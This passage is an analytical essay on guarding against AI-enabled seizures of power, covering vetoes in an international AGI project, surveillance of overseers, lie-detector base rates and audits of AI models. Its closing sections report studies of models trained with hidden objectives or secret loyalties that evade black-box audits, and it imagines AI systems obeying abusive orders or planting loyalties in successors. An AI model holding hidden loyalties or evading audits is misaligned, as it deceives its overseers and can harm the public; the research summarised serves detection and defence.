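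If governments do create a joint project, they could still divide control within it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) outlines one led by the United States and eight other founding members, called "Intelsat for AGI" after the organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, so it could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what limits to place on its goals, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

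With nine founders, any four could therefore block a major decision. The United States could block anything alone, because everyone else together would have only 48 percent. The other eight founders would own 15 percent between them, so their influence would come mainly from the second requirement.

A government could ignore the votes by taking over the data centers, so the proposal puts half the computing power outside the United States and gives the leaders of every founding country access to switches that can shut the data centers down. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and divide them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. An American president who wanted sole control would need the help of five foreign governments. But running the AI requires unlocking the weights,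 so encryption protects a stored model better than one already in use, for which the shutdown switches matter more.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) would give other countries a say in only a few decisions, to make the plan more acceptable to Washington and less likely to be slowed by bureaucracy. But if the American government were captured, it would still run the project day to day. Forethought describes the work as unfinished and lists slow decisions, incompetence and weaker security among the risks.

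### How one body notices that another has fallen

A veto is useful only if its holders can recognize a bad proposal. Suppose the first of the two seven-member committees drafts changes to the AI and the second reviews them. If the second committee is honest but so poorly informed that it approves half of what a corrupt first committee sends it, the chance of a successful takeover is about 1.7 percent. That is half the risk with one committee, but about fifteen times the risk with two well-informed ones. Monitoring is still necessary when power is divided, though what needs monitoring may change.

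*AI 2040* proposes "total research transparency," under which companies would publish how they train their models, including the code, experiments and results. Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about everything except the weights. Customers' conversations would stay private. In the full version of the plan, outsiders could buy time on the research computers to run their own experiments, and a public record would show what researchers did there.

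This approach exposes projects more than people. It records people at work but doesn't examine their bank accounts or friendships, and nobody has to judge whether an executive is lying. If the executive on the seven-member committee arranged for a model to be trained to put one person's instructions first, outside experts could find this in the training data without knowing who had asked for it.

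Publishing the methods would also help other companies catch up, particularly if governments slowed the leaders down. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview by 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo says he wants companies in several countries to have roughly equal AI. He doesn't think this is enough, because a dozen chief executives and a few presidents could still form an oligarchy. Openness is meant to let everyone else check how these people use their AI, much as ingredient labels let shoppers check a food company's claims.

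He also thinks government audits alone would not be enough. If only the government can see how a company trains its AI, a president could secretly order the company to make the AI loyal to him. Publication would help expose that order, but people who saw a takeover coming would still need a way to prevent it. Kokotajlo concedes that even full openness might not stop a president determined to become a dictator.

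Current practice is far from this. In a July 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, a researcher at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described assessing risks at leading companies. The evaluators had to explain in advance how each question related to the risk of AI escaping human control. They could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Companies could redact what they had shared, and for months only a small group inside METR could discuss the material. Even with a formal veto, an oversight body with this little information would probably miss a well-hidden secret loyalty.

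Openness on this scale would expose some of the companies' most valuable secrets. The plan includes a rough guess that two-thirds of advances in AI methods would leak to covert projects. It also gives only a 5 to 20 percent chance that governments adopt it or something like it. The fallback is independent auditors, but then the public has to trust that the auditors are honest, competent and well enough informed.

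Governments are harder to scrutinize because much of their most dangerous AI use is secret. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that companies often can't see how officials use their models because contracts forbid them to keep the data. It adds that legislators often lack both access and expertise. Human staff have provided another check by refusing orders, as various military commanders did during South Korea's constitutional crisis in 2024. Obedient AI systems might have carried out those orders.

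Forethought proposes letting the other branches of government see more. Officials would have to log their use of AI and preserve the logs as federal records. Software would automatically report suspicious behavior to a congressional committee or to a special court like the one that reviews intelligence surveillance in secret. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would get more capacity to examine AI in national security, and whistleblowers in that field would be free to speak to Congress.

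Legislators and judges would also need AI to keep up with an executive branch sped up by AI. If they used the same model as the officials they were checking, a hidden loyalty in that model could compromise both groups. As Madison would have expected, a Congress controlled by the president's opponents has more reason to read the logs than one full of allies.

These measures may be adopted only if someone designs them early. Forethought expects any government-led AI project to begin in a crisis, when officials will use whatever plan already exists. It wants someone to prepare a design now, with outside audits, a board that represents several interests, and powers that expire unless lawmakers renew them. Some existing rules are weaker. American policy on autonomous weapons, for example, rests on a Defense Department directive that the department could withdraw at any time.

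### The price of a veto

Each additional body whose approval is required can also block decisions. With two independent committees, the chance that at least one has a corrupt majority is about 6.6 percent, twice the figure for a single committee. A corrupt committee could not seize the AI alone, but it could refuse to approve a needed repair until the other committee gave it something in return. Madison had a similar worry about giving the president an absolute veto over laws. He thought presidents might be too timid to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in extraordinary ones.

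Honest bodies can deadlock as well. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China each have the means to destroy the other's newer data centers if their agreement breaks down. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical reply to the AI Futures Project, objects that the plan has no adequate procedure for settling disputes before either country does so. Two sides that can veto each other's progress need a way to resolve an ordinary disagreement about whether a model is safe.

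Delay does the most harm when an AI system is already causing damage. If each committee needs three days to meet and they meet one after the other, a dangerous model might run for six days before anyone could stop it. One solution is to let either committee pause the AI immediately and require both to approve a restart. That suits a body mainly worried about reckless deployment. It works less well if the AI is defending hospitals or power stations against a cyberattack, because a pause would then do harm too, and a captured committee could threaten one to gain leverage.

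## The case that surveillance of overseers is itself a means of capture

A surveillance system gives power to whoever runs it. Someone who could read seven overseers' messages, bank records and AI logs would soon learn if any of them were in debt or having an affair. They could then threaten the overseers, discredit them in public or choose which of them to accuse of conspiracy. Critics conclude that surveillance would make an oversight body easier to capture, because a plotter could control it through the monitor instead of having to win over a majority.

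### A contest for one office

A plotter with a 20 percent chance of corrupting each member of a seven-member committee, independently of the others, has about a 3.3 percent chance of corrupting a majority. If the committee has a single monitor whose findings the members always accept, the plotter can also capture the committee by corrupting the monitor alone. If the chance of corrupting the monitor is also 20 percent, the overall chance of capture rises to about 23 percent, and the members' independence from one another does little to protect the committee.

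A corrupt monitor could use blackmail to give a plotter control of the committee. Suppose the plotter is a member who needs three more votes, and there is a one-in-three chance that the monitor's files contain something ruinous about any given colleague. The plotter then has about a 32 percent chance of being able to blackmail at least three of the other six members. Blackmail is also less likely to be exposed than recruitment, because a colleague with a secret to protect has a strong reason not to report the plot.

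False accusations could work too. Suppose that expelling a member takes a majority of the others, and that the plotter has two allies. The monitor fabricates a case against one of the four loyal members. The plotters need to convince only one of the remaining three, and the vote passes 4–2. The committee now has six members, half of them in the plot. The plotters can then expel another loyal member 3–2 without any help and hold three of the five remaining seats. When the committee was split 3–3, the loyal members could have expelled the plotter by the same 3–2 vote. The advantage goes to whichever side can produce an accusation first, which is likely to be the side with the monitor.

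These examples assume that the members trust the monitor's reports. Members who could check the underlying evidence would be harder to fool. Three American cases better show how people use this kind of access.

### Hoover's files

J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI for 48 years, until he died in office in May 1972, seven years past the mandatory retirement age. The Senate's Church Committee later investigated the intelligence agencies' domestic activities. *Political Abuse of Intelligence Information*, part of the committee's 1976 final report, concluded that White House officials had obtained information from the FBI about their opponents and critics. The FBI had also volunteered such information, sometimes apparently to win favor.

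Much of this required no new spying because the White House could ask for a "name check," a search of the FBI's existing files. Agents passed on what they found without verifying it. In 1967, after seven senators criticized the bombing of North Vietnam, an aide to President Lyndon Johnson requested a memo on all of them. One entry included a senator's remark that the FBI was a major threat to America. Time magazine reported in December 1975 that the FBI had checked 15 members of Barry Goldwater's Senate staff during the 1964 campaign and found a traffic violation and a love affair.

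Officials inside the FBI had doubts but seldom refused. In 1968 Johnson wanted phone records showing whom Richard Nixon's running mate, Spiro Agnew, had been calling. Cartha DeLoach, an FBI executive, didn't want to contact the phone company late at night. By his account, Johnson came on the line and reminded him who was commander in chief. Hoover told DeLoach not to give in, but ordered the check the next day.

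Hoover also used the files to protect the FBI from the people who were supposed to oversee it. According to Time, the FBI opened a file on every new member of Congress and noted the member's probable attitude toward the bureau. When a Senate subcommittee considered investigating the FBI's electronic eavesdropping in the mid-1960s, agents prepared special memos on each of its six members. Hale Boggs, the House majority leader, complained in 1971 that public figures could lose their freedom of speech as easily "by the fear of surveillance as by the fact of surveillance."

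Presidents also had reason to fear Hoover. In 1971 William Sullivan, a disaffected assistant director, warned the Nixon administration that Hoover might use the records of the administration's secret wiretaps to stop it from retiring him. Sullivan took the records out of Hoover's offices, and they ended up in a White House safe. Nixon's adviser John Ehrlichman later testified that Hoover was "not above blackmailing the President." But Ehrlichman was answering a lawsuit over the wiretaps and had an obvious motive to blame Hoover, who had since died, and his testimony doesn't show that Hoover ever made a threat. Hoover may not have needed to make one because, as the Church Committee found, people in Congress and the administration widely and correctly believed that the FBI had damaging information about politicians.

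Hoover used this position to keep his job, strengthen the FBI and pursue some political causes, but he did not take over the government. His career is strong evidence that a monitor can escape its overseers' control, but weaker evidence that it can rule them.

### The CIA and the Senate's computers

In 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee began examining how the CIA had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects. Its staff read the agency's documents at a CIA-provided site in Virginia, on a section of a CIA computer network set aside for them. The CIA later suspected that the staff had obtained an internal review it had never meant to share. In January 2014 CIA director John Brennan told the committee's leaders that the agency had searched the staff's section of the network.

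Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, made the dispute public in March and said the search might have violated the separation of powers. Brennan denied that the CIA had hacked the Senate's computers. In July the CIA's own inspector general, David Buckley, found that five employees, two lawyers and three computer staff, had improperly accessed the committee's files or caused others to do so. He also found that CIA personnel had read some of the Senate staff's emails, and Brennan apologized.

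The agency had asked the Justice Department to consider whether the Senate staff had committed a crime. Buckley found that this referral had no factual basis, because its author had relied on inaccurate information. The department declined to pursue either side. A review board appointed by Brennan later recommended against punishing the five employees, partly because the rules for the shared network had been unclear.

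The CIA did not capture the committee, which published a long summary of its findings that December. But the people under investigation had been able to watch their investigators and then accuse them of a crime. An AI oversight body could put itself in the same position by working on a developer's computers or relying on the developer's models. The developer would then have a record of every question the inspectors asked, and could see which inspectors were getting close to something embarrassing.

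### The senators' phone records

In October 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, released a September 2023 FBI document showing that agents had analyzed the phone records of eight Republican senators and one Republican member of the House. The analysis was part of the investigation, by then led by special counsel Jack Smith, into Donald Trump's efforts to overturn the 2020 election. The records covered January 4 to 7, 2021, and included the times, lengths and numbers of calls, but not their content.

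Smith's lawyers replied that the collection was lawful, proper and consistent with Justice Department policy. Trump and his associates had called members of Congress while trying to delay the certification of the election, and the records could help show who spoke to whom. In a deposition that December, Smith said he would have obtained Democratic senators' records if Trump had called Democrats.

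The senators saw it as spying by political opponents. Kash Patel, the FBI's new director, announced that he had fired employees and disbanded the squad involved. In November, Congress passed a provision that let senators sue for at least $500,000 if investigators obtained their data without telling them. The House voted 426–0 to repeal it a week later, but the repeal also needed the Senate's agreement. In January 2026 the House attached a repeal to a spending package, and Lindsey Graham, one of the eight senators, held the package up in protest. Smith defended his investigation at a public House hearing the same month.

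This is the hardest of the three cases to judge, because the investigators were looking into a suspected attempt to keep power illegitimately. A monitor on the seven-member committee would have the same job. Supporters can say that the FBI followed a reasonable lead and took only four days of records, while critics can say that officials serving under one party secretly examined the contacts of the other party's legislators. Both descriptions fit the known facts, and the dispute gave the FBI's next leaders a justification for dismissing the people who had done the monitoring.

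Smith's office also sought records for a phone number belonging to Senator Ted Cruz, but in this case a check worked. His phone company, AT&T, told Grassley that it had questioned the legal basis for the request, that Smith's office had not pursued it, and that the company had handed over nothing. AT&T could object because it held the data the investigators needed. A monitor with its own copy of every overseer's records would not face that obstacle.

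### Objections to *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project's plan would have governments register AI chips, inspect data centers and tap their networks to verify what the chips are doing. Although the plan monitors machines more than people, several critics believe a government could use the monitoring system for authoritarian ends. Their concern applies even more to a system that tracks overseers' calls and bank accounts.

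Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, argued that states have caused more of history's horrors than companies have, and that Plan A gives the state the structures it would need for repression. He added that the plan's inspections are meant to catch people who break the deal and would do little to catch a government that abuses it. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) answered that the American government can already look inside data centers. A president can also commandeer a company under the Defense Production Act, or ruin it with export controls. The response predicts that the plan's taps will spread power by letting the public and foreign governments see what Washington can already see.

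This reply is only partly convincing. One reader pointed out that exercising the existing powers uses up a president's political capital, and that the government might lose in court. Taps already in place would remove some of these obstacles. One of the writers conceded in the same discussion that the plan would increase government involvement in AI, and called this a real downside for anyone who expects governments to behave badly.

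Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes a similar objection from the technology writer Ramez Naam, who accepts that the plan has anti-authoritarian aims but considers its proposals "profoundly authoritarian." Mowshowitz thinks it hyperbolic to equate limits on computing with the worst governments in history, and complains that Naam offers no alternative for a world with superintelligence. The complaint is fair, but a lack of alternatives would not make the plan's machinery any safer. The debate also has an American bias. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan ignores the possibility that AI will further concentrate power in China's Party-state.

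A government might also adopt only the parts of the plan it likes. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander compares the plan's chip rules to those for drugs such as Xanax, which require manufacturers and pharmacies to register and accept inspections and have not created a police state. But he admits that a less idealistic government could pass the measures that concentrate power and drop those that spread it, such as by banning new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, without forcing companies to publish their research.

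Another critic argued more generally, in an online discussion, that every plan to avoid concentrating power has a close variant in which the people carrying it out keep the power for themselves, and that they will always prefer that variant. A defender of the plan replied that rule by several governments, some democratic, would still be much less bad than rule by one dictator. On the seven-member committee, the corresponding danger is that the chair keeps logging everyone's AI use but stops sending copies of the logs to outsiders. The committee could guard against this by having the AI refuse to work for anyone, including the chair, whenever the copies stop arriving.

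Under *AI 2040*, a few powers could each trigger a worldwide halt in AI computing, which would hurt them along with everyone else. In remarks that Mowshowitz also quotes, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, considers this a big improvement on a switch that lets its owners cut off their enemies and exempt themselves. Expulsion from an oversight body is selective like that switch, because only the accused loses a seat. Suspending all seven members' access during an inquiry would make a false accusation less attractive, but it would also leave the AI without anyone to direct it.

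Lie detectors raise the same problem of exemption. Daniel Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that things could go very badly if powerful people used detectors on others but never had to take the test themselves, because they could purge anyone who might expose them. He still opposes a ban, because a secret military project might build the detectors anyway and leave a country's ruler as their only user. He would rather have many companies in many countries develop them, so that voters could ask politicians to visit a tester with a good reputation. Seven overseers could similarly agree that anyone who orders a test must take the same one from a tester their rivals trust.

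### Allies as supervisors

A reader of Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups raised a simpler possibility, which they called the "cynical world" and did not endorse. A leader who believes in the danger might respond by appointing allies to supervise the AI companies and moving against people the leader already dislikes. In that world, leaders who fear a coup mainly want to make sure that anyone who carries one out is on their side, and may even speed up the AI race.

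Another reader answered that only one person or a small, close group can win this way, and that allies can turn on whoever appointed them. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both installed and supported dictators whose loyalty was doubtful.

The answer is weakest for the person who makes the appointments. Most of the seven members have too little chance of winning a contest for power to prefer it to shared control. A member who chooses the monitor might have a much better chance, because that choice determines whose secrets are exposed and who is accused. Outsiders would also struggle to tell a self-serving appointment from a sincere one, since both would come with the same warnings about conspiracy.

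### Harms of secrecy and harms of watching

Much of what Hoover did depended on secrecy and his personal control of the files. Senators could not read or correct their own entries, and no rival office had a copy. The Church Committee found that many illegal or abusive domestic operations ended only after Congress or the press exposed them or threatened to. The CIA also acted alone in its search, which became a scandal once the other side heard about it. Both episodes would have been much harder to carry out for a monitor that had to answer to several rival groups, all with access to its records.

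Other harms would remain even if the monitor were honest and everyone knew the rules. Boggs's complaint was partly about fear, which does not depend on misuse. A member who knows that a file exists may avoid angering anyone who might later read it. Files also outlast the people who compile them. Sullivan carried the wiretap records out of Hoover's offices to protect the administration from blackmail, and a less friendly official could have carried them to someone else. Collecting an overseer's medical, financial and family details creates this risk immediately.

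The phone-records case involves both types of harm. The senators objected to the secrecy, but telling them at the time might have warned people under investigation. They also objected to anyone in the executive branch knowing whom they had called, and later disclosure could not undo that. More openness would therefore have addressed only some of their complaints.

### What a safer monitor would look like

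Supporters can accept most of this and still defend a narrower kind of surveillance. The monitor would record only official acts, including use of the committee's AI. Rival groups would share control of the monitor. Outsiders could later inspect its work, including every search it had made.

Limiting the records to official acts would remove most of the material for blackmail. Under that limit, the FBI would have had nothing to report about the love affair of Goldwater's employee. Some cases would still be unclear, since a senator's call about certifying an election is arguably an official act even on a private phone.

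In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo described a way to narrow the search. Personal data would stay with its owner, and an auditing program would examine it, answer one specific question and delete itself. For an overseer, the question might be whether they had asked an AI to hide anything from their colleagues. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asked whether a would-be dictator could still get at the data. Kokotajlo replied that governments already collect a great deal of it, and that the program would restrict what they do with it. He acknowledged that governments might use those limits as an excuse to collect more, but thought this a poor reason to reject the limits. His reply is weaker for an oversight body that does not yet collect its members' personal data, because the auditing program could give it a reason to start.

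Sharing control makes the monitor harder to capture. Suppose three monitors, chosen by rival groups, must all agree before anyone can make an accusation, and a plotter has an independent 20 percent chance of corrupting each one. The chance of corrupting all three is 0.8 percent, and the overall risk to the seven-member committee falls from about 23 percent to about 4 percent. However, there is a 49 percent chance that at least one monitor is corrupt and could block a true accusation. If any two monitors could make an accusation, there would be about a 10 percent chance that corrupt monitors could make a false one, and the same chance that they could block a true one.

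Records can be inspected later only if they survive. In 1967 a White House aide told DeLoach that Johnson wanted no record of a request for information about several officials. DeLoach wrote it down anyway because he thought all White House instructions should be on record, and the Church Committee could later cite his memo. After Hoover's death, his secretary had the papers at his house burned or shredded. She testified that they contained no official business, but nobody could check this without the copies that rival groups might have held.

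Governments often promise inspection and then restrict it. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, gives examples from countries usually considered democratic. It reports that oversight bodies could not inspect the raw data collected under British and French surveillance laws, and that members of parliament learned of secret risk-scoring systems, including a Dutch program to find welfare fraud, only after leaks. The paper proposes public logs that outsiders could verify cryptographically, but calls the existing tools for this brittle. An oversight body that adopted these tools today would still need people with the authority to demand the underlying records.

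The narrower system also collects much less information. It would miss a pact made in private until one of the plotters did something on the committee's own systems.

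## Can surveillance detect a conspiracy among a few people?

A monitor can miss a plotter or accuse a loyal overseer. Its sensitivity is the share of plotters it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of loyal overseers it flags. The chance that a flagged person is a plotter also depends on the base rate, which is the share of plotters among the people monitored. If plotters are rare, even a fairly accurate monitor will flag mostly loyal overseers, because there are so many more of them.

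### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (US National Research Council, 2003) gives the standard illustration, in which 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, all take a polygraph test. The polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions, and an examiner uses them to judge whether the person is lying. If the agency sets the threshold for failure low enough to catch 8 of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail, so only about one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. With a higher threshold, only 39 loyal employees fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass.

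Even this example assumes a more accurate polygraph than the National Research Council expected in real screening. Its accuracy index is 0.90, meaning a randomly chosen liar would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person 90 percent of the time. The 57 studies the council relied on all concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, so examiners could ask about one known event. Someone screening for unknown offenses has to ask vaguer questions, and an honest person may not be sure of the right answer.

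The council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for agencies to rely on when screening employees. In October 2006 the Department of Energy, whose laboratories had prompted much of the debate, stopped using the polygraph to screen people without specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

### The same test on seven overseers

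Plotters may be much more common among people who control powerful AI than spies are among government employees. Suppose that 5 percent of overseers conspire, which is 50 times the rate in the council's example, and that the test still catches 80 percent of plotters and wrongly flags 16 percent of loyal overseers. Out of 1,000 overseers, it would flag 40 of the 50 plotters and 152 of the 950 loyal overseers, so about one in five of those flagged would be guilty.

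A loyal committee member has an 84 percent chance of passing. If all seven members are loyal, the chance that they all pass is 0.84⁷, or about 30 percent, so there is about a 70 percent chance that at least one fails. A committee that expelled everyone who failed would lose, on average, about one loyal member per round of testing.

The stricter threshold nearly eliminates this problem. A loyal committee would have only about a 3 percent chance of a false alarm, and a flagged member would have about a 73 percent chance of being guilty. But four plotters in five would pass, and passing would lower the chance that a member is plotting only from 5 percent to about 4 percent. The National Research Council found that security officials widely believe passing a polygraph clears a person of suspicion, and warned that agencies might relax other precautions as a result.

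A plot by several members is easier to notice than a plot by one. With the looser threshold, three or more members would fail about 88 percent of the time if four were plotting, and about 9 percent of the time if all were loyal. But if one committee in a hundred contained such a plot, a committee with three or more failures would still have only about a 9 percent chance of containing one. Plotters could also prepare for the test together.

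The test is much more informative when there is already evidence against someone. If there is a 50 percent chance, based on logs of AI use, that a member is a plotter, failing the test raises that chance to about 83 percent. For the same reason, the council found polygraphs more useful for questioning criminal suspects than for screening a workforce. It advised agencies that screen employees to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, not as grounds for action against the employee.

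### Testing people again

Retesting seems likely to reduce false accusations. If the errors in two tests are independent, a loyal member has about a 2.6 percent chance of failing both, and a member who fails both has about a 57 percent chance of being guilty, compared with 21 percent after one failure.

But many errors would not be independent. A loyal member who fails because interrogation makes them anxious will probably be anxious the next time too. Suppose that after one failure, a loyal member has an 80 percent chance of failing again and a plotter has a 95 percent chance. Someone who fails twice then has only about a 24 percent chance of being guilty, so the second test adds very little.

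The same problem applies to plotters the test misses. If each test has 80 percent sensitivity and the results are independent, three tests would catch a plotter about 99 percent of the time. If a plotter who can beat the test once can always beat it, three tests catch no more plotters than one, or 80 percent. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow for years while working at the FBI. The National Research Council judged that three polygraphs over 15 years, under the lenient standard the FBI later used, would probably not have exposed him before he did considerable damage.

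Combining different kinds of evidence helps more than repeating the same test if they fail for different reasons. Anxiety may affect a polygraph, but it cannot create a bank deposit or an instruction in an AI log. A second polygraph examiner adds less if they have seen the first one's verdict. The council pointed out that examiners who know earlier results will tend to agree with one another, which makes the test look more reliable but probably makes it less accurate.

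### How Aldrich Ames passed

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who worked on Soviet operations, began selling secrets to the KGB in April 1985. Soviet authorities soon arrested many of the CIA's sources and executed several of them. Ames passed two polygraphs while he was spying, although neither result was clean.

During a polygraph test in May 1986, Ames reacted to a question about whether a foreign intelligence service had tried to recruit him. He said that his job involved recruiting Soviets and that he worried they might approach him in Rome, where he was about to work. The examiner accepted this, repeated the questions and passed him. The FBI examined the charts in 1993 and concluded that the examiner had never resolved the first reaction and that Ames had also shown signs of deception about leaking secrets.

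During a polygraph test in April 1991, Ames reacted to a question about hiding contacts with foreigners, and the examiner ended the session without a verdict. Four days later, he passed a test with a different examiner. Ames said the KGB had never trained him to beat the polygraph and had only advised him to relax.

His money was better evidence. In 1989 he paid $540,000 in cash for a house, and that November a colleague reported that he was living beyond his means. But the investigator responsible soon left for a two-month training course and then had to follow other leads. The 1991 examiners knew vaguely about the money but asked only the routine financial questions. The FBI arrested Ames in February 1994, more than four years after the tip, and an AI oversight body might not have that long.

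Financial surveillance also produced a false lead. The same investigator had earlier investigated another CIA employee for about a year who was spending far more than their salary. The money came from a spouse's inheritance, but the CIA still took away the employee's access to sensitive operations. The inquiry also diverted the only investigator assigned to find the source of the losses. False accusations can thus harm both the people accused and the search for real plotters. According to the National Research Council, the CIA at one point had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which left officers effectively suspended, sometimes for years.

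### AI lie detectors

AI might succeed at detecting lies where the polygraph has failed, because it can look for patterns in what people say that a human listener would miss. It wouldn't need to be very accurate to outperform people, since *Influence of Stimulus Layout and Social Presence on Deception-Related Eye Movements* puts unaided human accuracy at roughly 54 percent, when guessing would give 50.

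The largest review of AI lie detection, *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026), covers 25 years of research on written and transcribed statements. It combined the results of 3,653 models and found an average accuracy of 74.4 percent when half the statements were lies. Older methods in which trained people score statements by hand reach about 70 percent.

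If a detector were right 74.4 percent of the time about both plotters and loyal members, it would do worse on the seven-member committee than the council's hypothetical polygraph. A flagged member would have about a 13 percent chance of being guilty, and if all seven members were loyal, there would be an 87 percent chance of at least one false accusation. When lies are rare, a detector may do worse than simply assuming everyone is honest. Loconte and colleagues estimate that if 90 percent of the statements belong to one category, the average model is right about 84 percent of the time, while always choosing that category would be right 90 percent of the time.

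Loconte and colleagues estimate an accuracy of about 80 percent for lies collected in online experiments, but only 62 percent for those from offline experiments, such as laboratory tasks and in-person interviews. The 62 percent figure is uncertain, ranging from 45 to 76 percent, but questioning an overseer would probably be more like an interview than an online survey. At 62 percent accuracy, a flagged member would have only about an 8 percent chance of being guilty.

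Most of this research also concerns lies very unlike those that would hide a plot. About 42 percent of the reports used fake reviews, and only 12 percent used statements whose truth researchers could fully verify. Detectors often fail on subjects they weren't trained on. In earlier studies that the review cites, a model trained to spot false opinions did no better than chance on false statements about intentions, which is the kind of lie an overseer would tell by falsely denying plans for a takeover.

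The stakes of courtroom testimony are closer to those of a conspiracy. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) describes work by Miah and colleagues in which AI was barely better than chance at detecting lies in hotel reviews and opinions about friends, but nearly 80 percent accurate on real trials. Lies told under pressure may therefore be easier to detect. But researchers seldom know for certain who lied in court. Loconte and colleagues classify judges' decisions as inferred evidence of deception, so a detector trained on them might learn to predict which witnesses a court will disbelieve.

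Studies of brain activity can report higher accuracy, but they often test very few people. *Neurophysiological Approaches to Lie Detection* describes an experiment in which an algorithm used electrical signals from the scalps of 10 people to judge, with 81.9 percent accuracy, whether they recognized the faces they saw. We can't infer from 10 volunteers how well the method would work on a politician who had months to prepare.

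Recognition tests are more plausible when investigators already know something about the plot, but they are of little use for discovering one that nobody suspects. In a concealed information test, a person sees several possible details of an event, and the examiner looks for an unusual response to the true one. If investigators had found the place where two overseers met secretly, they could include its address among several others. A loyal member should respond to all the addresses alike, unless the real one had leaked.

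In lie-detection experiments, participants usually lie because a researcher tells them to, and they lose little if caught. A lying overseer could lose far more and would have time to rehearse, perhaps with an AI that imitates the detector. A loyal member who has been publicly accused might also fail the test because of the accusation. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful people can respond like liars when others believe they are guilty.

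Newer AI may do better than these studies suggest. Loconte and colleagues searched the literature in March 2025, and only 12 of the reports in their statistical analysis tested large language models. These models did slightly worse than simpler statistical methods, but researchers had mostly prompted them without training them to detect lies. The results are therefore weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. But a better model would still need good examples to learn from, and nobody has a large collection of statements, known to be true or false, by coup plotters and wrongly suspected officials.

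Peter McCluskey's 70 percent estimate for *AI 2040*, from the Bayesian Investor review, is a personal judgment that covers lie detection for both AIs and humans. Lie detection may be easier to develop for AIs, because researchers can train a model to lie, test it thousands of times and examine its internal workings, none of which they can do with human officials. Studies of human lies so far support a lower estimate for humans.

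A reliable detector would also have to persuade its users. The title of *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) indicates that people wrongly reject confident AI accusations.

A committee might ignore a correct warning about a trusted colleague. Loconte and colleagues cite experiments in which human involvement made an accurate detector's results worse, and others in which people trusted the software too much.

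### Plots without a human partner

Honesty tests and surveillance of contacts are ways to detect a secret that people share, but a plotter who relies on AI may have no human accomplice. Forethought estimates that if AI systems become as efficient as the human brain, a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030. A plotter working only with AI could truthfully deny having a secret agreement with another person, and their phone and bank records might show nothing unusual.

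The evidence would instead be in the instructions the overseer gave, the code and data used to train new models, and the models. Some of it would look like ordinary business. In one of Forethought's scenarios, engineers want an AI that replaces senior staff to follow ethical rules as well as the law, but managers successfully argue against this because it would hurt productivity. The resulting system will follow unethical instructions as long as they are legal, which could include an instruction to plant a secret loyalty in its successor.

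Base rates are a problem for logs, too. Suppose the committee and its staff send the AI a million requests a year, 10 of which belong to a plot. A filter that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags one innocent request in a thousand would produce 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. But a reviewer can check each flagged request against the sender's duties, which at five minutes each would take about 84 hours a year. By contrast, the National Research Council found no more accurate test to follow a failed polygraph, so every failure led either to a long investigation or to lingering suspicion.

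### Auditing the AI itself

Logs may not reveal a loyalty that someone planted before logging began. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues mention a publicly deployed model that consulted one person's views before it answered some politically sensitive questions. This behavior alone doesn't prove a secret loyalty, which by their definition must be deliberate and undisclosed.

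Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains how Kwon and colleagues classify secretly loyal models by two features, which are how wide a range of situations activates the loyalty and how freely the model can choose how to act on it. At one extreme, a fixed phrase triggers a fixed action, and at the other, the model constantly looks for ways to help whoever it secretly serves. Auditors might never type the phrase that triggers the first kind. The second kind would have more opportunities to reveal its loyalty, but it could also judge when it was safe to act.

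In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an experiment in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. Its trainers had taught it to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Tools that examine a model's internal activity could help uncover it, while asking the model never worked under realistic conditions. The result is encouraging, but the teams knew they were looking for something planted, whereas an oversight body would first have to decide whether there was anything to find.

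Later experiments on secret loyalties were less encouraging. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger trained models of three sizes to favor one politician. If a user held extreme views that would help the politician, the models encouraged the user to act on those views, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of the conversations meant to trigger it, and in at most 1 percent of those about a different politician.

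Lamerton and Roger then gave auditors increasing amounts of information. Auditors who didn't have the politician's name never exposed the loyalty with any of five standard ways of questioning the models, even when they knew what kind of user would trigger it. When they had the name, direct questioning exposed the loyalty in 10 to 17 percent of attempts, but in 3 percent or fewer if the trainers had mixed the incriminating examples into a larger amount of harmless data.

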